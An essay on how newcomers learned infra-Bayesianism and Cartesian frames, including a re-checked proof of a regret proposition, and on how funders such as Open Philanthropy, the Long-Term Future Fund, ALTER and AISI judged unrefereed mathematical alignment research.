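| A hypothesis about how the world responds to policies | Belief function | Law |
| What the sets contain | Measures with a constant b | Ordinary probability distributions |

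Newcomers can't ignore the older notation, because Diffractor and Vanessa's sequence contains some results that are "not covered anywhere else", according to the note in which they recommend Gelb. Several of the explanations written in between are also out of date. Thomas Larsen's introduction to the decision theory gives the agent infinite utility when it contradicts a prediction, while in Matolcsi's prize entry a year later, the same event removes all the agent's losses.

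### One proposition, proved twice

In her third post, Gelb re-proves Proposition 12 from one of the original proof posts. The proposition is that if a prior gives some weight to every law in a learnable collection, the best policy for that prior learns them all.

Both proofs start with the same step. Since the collection is learnable, there is a policy whose regret goes to 0 on every law as the agent becomes more patient. The proofs also need its average regret, weighted by the prior, to go to 0, which isn't automatic when there are infinitely many laws. Gelb explains why it does in more detail than the original. For any small number ε, all but finitely many of the laws have a combined weight below ε/2. Regret is never more than 1, so these laws add less than ε/2 to the average. A sufficiently patient agent has regret below ε/2 on each of the remaining laws, so they also add less than ε/2,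 and the average is below ε.

From here Gelb's proof differs from the original. She assumes that the best policy fails to learn some law, takes the limit of its average regret one law at a time, and finds that the average stays above 0. The other policy would then be better than the best one, which is a contradiction.

Her version has a small gap. Taking the limit one law at a time requires the regret on each law to have a limit, but a policy can also fail to learn because its regret keeps rising and falling as the agent becomes more patient. A more direct argument avoids the problem. Let R be the average regret of the policy that learns, and w the prior's weight on one particular law. The best policy has an average regret of at most R. No regret is negative, so this one law can't contribute more than the whole average, and

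w × (regret of the best policy on this law) ≤ R.

The regret is therefore at most R/w. Since w is fixed and R goes to 0, the regret goes to 0. For example, if w is 0.1 and R is 0.002, the regret is at most 0.02.

The proposition is therefore correct in Gelb's setting, and probably more widely, since the argument uses only the size of each regret and not the content of the laws. But we know this because of the short proof, not because Gelb rewrote the long one. She rewrote it to teach the argument rather than to referee it, and had no particular reason to hunt for errors in the original. Her version is valuable because it made a step explicit enough for a reader to find a gap in it, but the rewritten proof needs checking too.

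The simpler setting also limits what a rewriting can reveal about the original. To prove that a best policy exists, Gelb needs the expected value of a payoff to depend continuously on the probability distribution. This closely resembles the claim that failed in Proposition 1. Her proof works for the case she teaches because a probability distribution always totals 1, which rules out the counterexample. Readers can't tell from it whether a later proof from 2020 depended on the false version.

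### What newcomers built

Some newcomers did learn enough to add to the theory. The Alignment Forum's list of posts on the subject includes *Infra-Bayesian Logic* by a user called harfe, *Infra-Bayesian haggling* by Hannah Gabor, and an interpretation of quantum mechanics within infra-Bayesian physicalism by a user called Yegreg. Two of these fit Diffractor and Vanessa's plans for the theory. In 2020, they had listed game theory and the internal logic of infradistributions among the topics of posts they had not yet written.

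Others wrote further explanations. The user Lorxus wrote about 12,000 words of math-heavy "redistillation" and also entered the ALTER prize for work on Kosoy's research agenda. *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, by CharlesRW, aims for the level of a high-school probability class and includes exercises. CharlesRW posted it "80%-baked" with an unfinished answer sheet, warned of possible mistakes and asked readers to point them out. Even with that warning, a beginner whose answer differs from the sheet's can't tell whose mistake it is.

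Most of the newcomers whose supervision is on record learned from the authors. Besides Matolcsi, Kosoy mentored others in the agent foundations track of MATS, the training programme. The posts on logic and haggling probably came from that programme or people around it. Gabor later commented on one of Gelb's drafts. The clearest exception is Aryal and colleagues, who worked without either author.

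Outside experts are hard to find because the theory is so difficult that most people need an author's help to learn it. By the time they can check a proof, they are no longer independent.

### What outside review would have changed

Newcomers had to deal with difficult material, notation that kept changing, and uncertainty about which results were safe to build on.

Review would have made the material a little easier for newcomers. Referees ask authors to fill in missing steps and cite related work, and Shimi found the links to earlier research too implicit. An economist who knew the 1993 paper could have told Kosoy and Appel about it, and newcomers with a background in decision theory could have started with that paper. But review could not have removed the functional analysis from the first main post. Exercises, videos and Gelb's slower order of topics helped learners more than a referee's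 report would have.

Journal publication would hardly have helped with the notation. It would have provided a fixed text to cite, but the definitions changed because the authors kept finding better ones. In a comment on the introduction, Appel wrote that he could now explain many of the later posts better from scratch. If he and Kosoy had waited for the definitions to settle, newcomers would have had stable notation, but only after several years with nothing to read. The changes also affected people who explained the theory. When a reader asked one newcomer for a plainer account, the newcomer doubted that it still made sense "now that the foundations have been changed a bunch".

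Review would have helped most with the third problem. Anyone who wanted to use Proposition 1 in 2021 had to find a comment to learn that it was false as stated, and there was no list of which later theorems somebody had checked. A referee who checked only the key steps could have caught that mistake, since an ordinary reader did. A reader of *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* asked whether the authors would publish in a peer-reviewed journal, and suggested that citable work would attract more researchers. The reader also asked for a list of open, tractable problems, which might have helped even more.

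So far, this uncertainty has probably done less harm than the difficulty of the mathematics, because few people got far enough to build on an unchecked theorem. The post on quantum mechanics is more likely than most to be undermined by an unnoticed error, since it relies on physicalism, which no journal is known to have refereed.

### Newcomers to Cartesian frames

There is much less evidence of this kind for Cartesian frames. Nobody seems to have made a video series about them, offered a bounty for an explanation or advertised for someone to explain them. One reason is that the definitions are simple and need less explaining, and the version for philosophers also serves as an introduction.

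The formal proof in HOL removed most of the third burden, at least for the decomposition theorem. Even so, there is little sign that Garrabrant ever got the group of everyday users he hoped for, so a lack of checking can't be the only thing keeping people from building on a theory. Garrabrant published finite factored sets the following year, which gave newcomers a reason to start there instead.

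## How did funders judge progress they could not check?

In November 2020, three months after the first infra-Bayesian posts, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 for her learning-theoretic agenda, the wider research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. The fund supports projects that its managers expect to improve the long-term future, and it made no larger grant in that round. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who had also announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, gave his reasons in the fund's report on the round, *November 2020* (2020). He had not had the chance to understand the agenda fully, so he "primarily relied on external references".

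Researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and elsewhere gave her strongly positive references. Not all of them thought her work was the most promising direction in the field, but almost all thought it was worth pursuing and that she should get the grant. Habryka also knew some of her other research and admired her critiques of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round.

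Habryka was unusually candid about what he didn't know. But his referees told him whether the research direction deserved money, and he doesn't mention asking anyone to check a proof. Kosoy was also a research associate at MIRI, so some of the praise came from her own organisation. In the same round, the fund made an anonymous grant to a PhD student. Its managers worried that donors could not hold them accountable for it, so they asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with no ties to the fund, to review the application. Donors face a similar problem when the fund manager can't follow the mathematics, but Habryka mentions no such reviewer for Kosoy.

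Kosoy had already won a smaller sum for writing clearly. In 2018, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev gave her agenda the $7,500 first prize in a contest with 12 entrants. They found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. They most liked that she explained why she had chosen her problems, in enough detail for people to disagree productively.

Much of the later money went to ALTER, a research and advocacy organisation in Israel that supports work on Kosoy's agenda. The EA Forum wiki entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $320,000 from the Future Fund (most of which ALTER returned), $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants and over $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The entry dates these totals to July 2022, but an earlier version with the same date omits the Lightspeed grant, so some of the money probably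 came later. Only the Lightspeed grant is specifically for learning-theoretic research. ALTER has other projects, so the other totals don't show how much went to infra-Bayesianism. The entry doesn't give the funders' reasons for any of the grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has at least explained how it sets grant amounts. Several "recommenders" each state how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating money to whatever they value most. A project that five out of six recommenders can't follow can still get money if the sixth values it highly, which suits a theory with very few readers. But the algorithm treats a high valuation the same way whether the recommender has read the proofs or is relying on a friend's good opinion of the author.

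The same people also advise several funders. Mowshowitz, who had helped award Kosoy's prize in 2018, was one of the twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). He also wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post*, a donor guide that lists ALTER among organisations working on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. The prize, the fund and the guide could therefore reflect one person's opinion rather than three independent ones.

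### The review that Open Philanthropy bought in 2016

Garrabrant was on MIRI's staff, so MIRI's donors also paid for Cartesian frames. One of them, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had earlier tried much harder than the other funders to find out whether MIRI's mathematics was any good. In 2016, it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it commissioned reviews of five recent results that MIRI had picked.

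Several people in this story were among the authors. Kosoy had written a draft on "optimal predictors", and Garrabrant was the lead author of two papers. Ramana Kumar, who probably later formalised Cartesian frames, had written a paper with Benya Fallenstein about getting HOL to reason about its own proofs. The fifth result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet settled. MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so no external reviewer saw it.

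The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Kumar's paper had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone else with the right background. The other three papers had two each. Two of the foundation's four technical advisers also reviewed each paper. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safer AI.

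The foundation described the reviewers' tasks in an email to MIRI, which Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, published with his replies to the reviews (Soares 2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*). The foundation asked external reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to our understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The foundation's own advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would reduce the risks from AI.

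### An outside expert reads a proof

Garrabrant wrote a paper with Soares and Jessica Taylor about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) worked through the proof of the paper's main theorem and found several problems in a lemma it relied on.

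One problem was that the proof used a probability bound that holds only for a fixed threshold, but its threshold depended on chance. For example, the probability of rolling at least 5 on a die is one third, but if the threshold is whatever number comes up, the probability of reaching it is 1. The reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its results, but suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. The reviewer also listed earlier work on delayed feedback that the authors had missed or described incorrectly.

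Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published clarifications, and the authors added them to the paper. In his reply, Soares wrote that Taylor had confirmed two points the reviewer had questioned, but he did not mention the random threshold. It isn't clear whether the reviewer ever looked at the repair.

Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the reviews before they were done. He said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called this result incorrect. He also estimated the chances that external reviewers would think each paper bad, mediocre or good.

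| Paper | Bad | Mediocre | Good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy on optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Garrabrant and others on probabilities for logical claims | 20% | 60% | 20% | Seems correct, but not very interesting |
| Garrabrant and others on delayed answers | 35% | 57% | 8% | Of little significance, with problems in the proofs |

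MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. A funder could still learn something from the unenthusiastic reviews, because this was not always true. The HOL paper impressed its external reviewer, who estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. A reader also doesn't need to know MIRI's philosophy to see that a bound for fixed thresholds doesn't apply to random ones.

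MIRI had a better case on significance. Soares agreed that neither of Garrabrant's papers was particularly compelling on its own. One showed how to respect the logical relations between claims, and the other how to learn from statistical patterns. The simple methods for each did not fit together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who saw one paper at a time could easily miss this connection.

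The experts also disagreed about how hard the work was. The reviewer who found the problem with the threshold thought a junior professor or postdoc with the right knowledge could reproduce the paper's results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other external reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. This reviewer complained of "hand-waving" but did not identify the errors in the lemma, so a funder who had hired only this reviewer would have been told the paper was easy without learning that its proof had a gap.

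The public learned less about Kosoy's paper because Open Philanthropy published external reviews only of finished work, and hers was still a draft. An outside check of her mathematics took place four years before infra-Bayesianism, but its findings are not public.

### Why MIRI got the money anyway

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Its advisers compared the work they reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning.

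Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment because so few people were clearly qualified to make one. It noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted to increase the number of people working on AI risk, recognise MIRI's early writing on the problem, and compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review. It said it could have made a case for any sum between zero and $1.5 million a year. The technical review was a reason to give less than the maximum, but it could not determine the amount.

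A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The foundation had never before found such a researcher who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made other grants in the area.

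One rave review is stronger evidence if the funder did not have to search for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an excellent result excites half of all leading researchers and a mediocre one excites a tenth. If a funder asks one of them, an excited reply is five times as likely for an excellent result as for a mediocre one. If the funder asks ten, getting at least one excited reply is only about 1.5 times as likely for an excellent result, because the chance is already 65% for a mediocre one. Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen reviewers about MIRI's other results, so its one enthusiastic review was probably weaker evidence than the same review from a single reviewer chosen at random. But a funder who hopes for rare, very large successes can reasonably accept that most experts will be unimpressed.

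Logical induction did prove useful elsewhere when Appel and Kosoy drew on this line of work for their regret bound. The 2017 grant may also have paid part of Garrabrant's salary while he developed Cartesian frames, since MIRI planned to spend most of the money on staff. Nobody could have reviewed Cartesian frames in 2017 because they did not exist yet. Grants mostly pay for future theorems, so even a careful funder can check only a researcher's earlier ones.

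### A prize with the author as judge

In 2022, ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Kosoy's agenda. Entrants had until 1 October 2023 to submit a post or paper on one of several topics, including infra-Bayesian logic, physicalism, and the traps that Matolcsi considered AIXI's worst defect. An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was hard to prove or an unexpected new definition with "an array of natural properties".

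Kosoy would select three finalists. She, Adam Shimi, Alex Appel and Daniel Filan would then each give every finalist between 0 and 4 points, and an entry needed at least 12 of the 16 points to win. Kosoy and Appel could together block an entry by giving it no points, since it could then get no more than 8. Shimi and Filan could do the same, but only after Kosoy had chosen the finalists. Shimi had not been sure that he understood all the original proofs. Employees of ALTER and close relatives of the judges could not enter, which guarded against favouritism but not against assumptions the judges shared.

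This process could have caught mistakes in the entries, since Kosoy and Appel were probably the two people best able to spot a misuse of their definitions. It was a much weaker check on the theory itself. The cube-root example that refuted Proposition 1 takes a few lines, so it would hardly have counted as a theorem that was difficult to prove. The terms also gave examples of earlier results that would have been good enough to win, including a definition from infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory that Matolcsi considered a failure. An entrant who agreed with him would have had little reason to expect a critique of the theory to win $50,000.

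The prize might have produced an outside expert, at least for a while. Kosoy promised entrants no mentoring, partly because she wanted to find people who could work with little guidance. A winner would have learned a good deal of the theory more independently than most newcomers did, although she and Appel often answered questions on the chat server. But her main reason for running the contest was to hire such people, and a winner who took a job at ALTER would no longer have been independent.

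It is unclear whether anyone won. ALTER planned to announce a winner but keep the scores private, so outsiders would not have learned how close the other entries came or whether the judges disagreed.

### What funders relied on instead

Habryka relied partly on Kosoy's track record. She had written dozens of posts and hundreds of comments over several years, a record that is hard to fake and includes much more material than one paper. A funder can also judge her criticisms of simpler work and assume that she is equally careful with her own. This is a sensible way to choose people, but it doesn't establish that a particular theorem is correct, as Voevodsky's mistaken lemma showed. And if a researcher's record consists mostly of unrefereed posts, a funder may be trusting some unchecked results because of other unchecked results.

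Trusted advisers can know far more about a problem than a referee who reads a single paper. Christiano's long experience may have let him see value in MIRI's research that the professors missed. But people acquire such knowledge by working with the researchers. Open Philanthropy avoided MIRI's older papers partly because Christiano might have collaborated on them. He also funded the 2018 contest in which Kosoy won first prize. His judgement may have been excellent each time, but a donor who knew he was involved in both decisions should not have treated them as independent.

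Clear explanations are the easiest sign of progress for a funder without mathematical training to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, made the best case for relying on them in an email that Soares published with his replies. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly consists of getting clearer about the problems, and that methods that end up in real systems will probably have "very simple cores". He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was "flailing around". If he was right, ALTER's prize rewarded the wrong thing, and a funder would learn more by asking to hear the main idea in three paragraphs than by counting hard theorems.

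But researchers can explain a theory's purpose clearly and still have a false proof, or explain a good theory badly. Soares found it "really difficult" to convey the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems, even after long conversations with Open Philanthropy. Clarity is most useful for judging relevance, because a listener can ask what would count as failure, or which real system a theorem describes, without following the proof.

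Refereed papers come closest to a real check, because their reviewers need not care whether the research programme succeeds. For infra-Bayesianism, such papers came too late to guide the early grants. Kosoy's bandit paper appeared in July 2025, more than four and a half years after the Long-Term Future Fund's decision, and the 2020 sequence remained unrefereed. But a funder who insisted on papers from the start might have pushed Kosoy towards results that journals already wanted and away from the questions that made her work unusual.

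Students who take up a theory spend months of their own time on it, an endorsement that takes more commitment than an upvote or a kind reference. They can also become its best critics, as Matolcsi did through the MATS programme. But funders partly create this interest. If a grant pays for mentoring, a prize and research jobs, more students will study the theory, and the next funder may count them as evidence of its promise. Open Philanthropy treated new researchers mainly as a benefit of funding MIRI, which is safer than treating them as evidence that MIRI's theorems were important.

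### Expert review in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a more conventional selection process on a much larger scale. The first round drew over 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and how easily others could act on the results, then invited 101 full proposals. After expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed these, 60 projects received funding, about one in thirteen of the original applications. The programme had £27 million available for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and projects could get up to £1 million each.

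The successful projects include work in mathematics and learning theory, though not necessarily work that resembles infra-Bayesianism. AISI's research agenda for learning theory, *Learning Theory*, is mainly about how training affects a model's behavior in new situations. It mentions changes in the input data and adversaries who choose the worst possible prompt, so a proposal based on Kosoy's robust regret bounds could plausibly fit. A proposal on Cartesian frames, which don't involve learning or training, would have been harder to match to the agenda. It isn't clear whether any of the 60 projects is about agent foundations.

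Reviewing a proposal is also different from checking a proof. A reviewer can judge whether a question is worth asking, whether someone has already answered it and whether the team is likely to make progress. If the team then publishes a 150-page theory, someone still has to read it and check the proofs. AISI could ask for that at the end of a grant, when there are theorems to check, but applications are now closed and, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.
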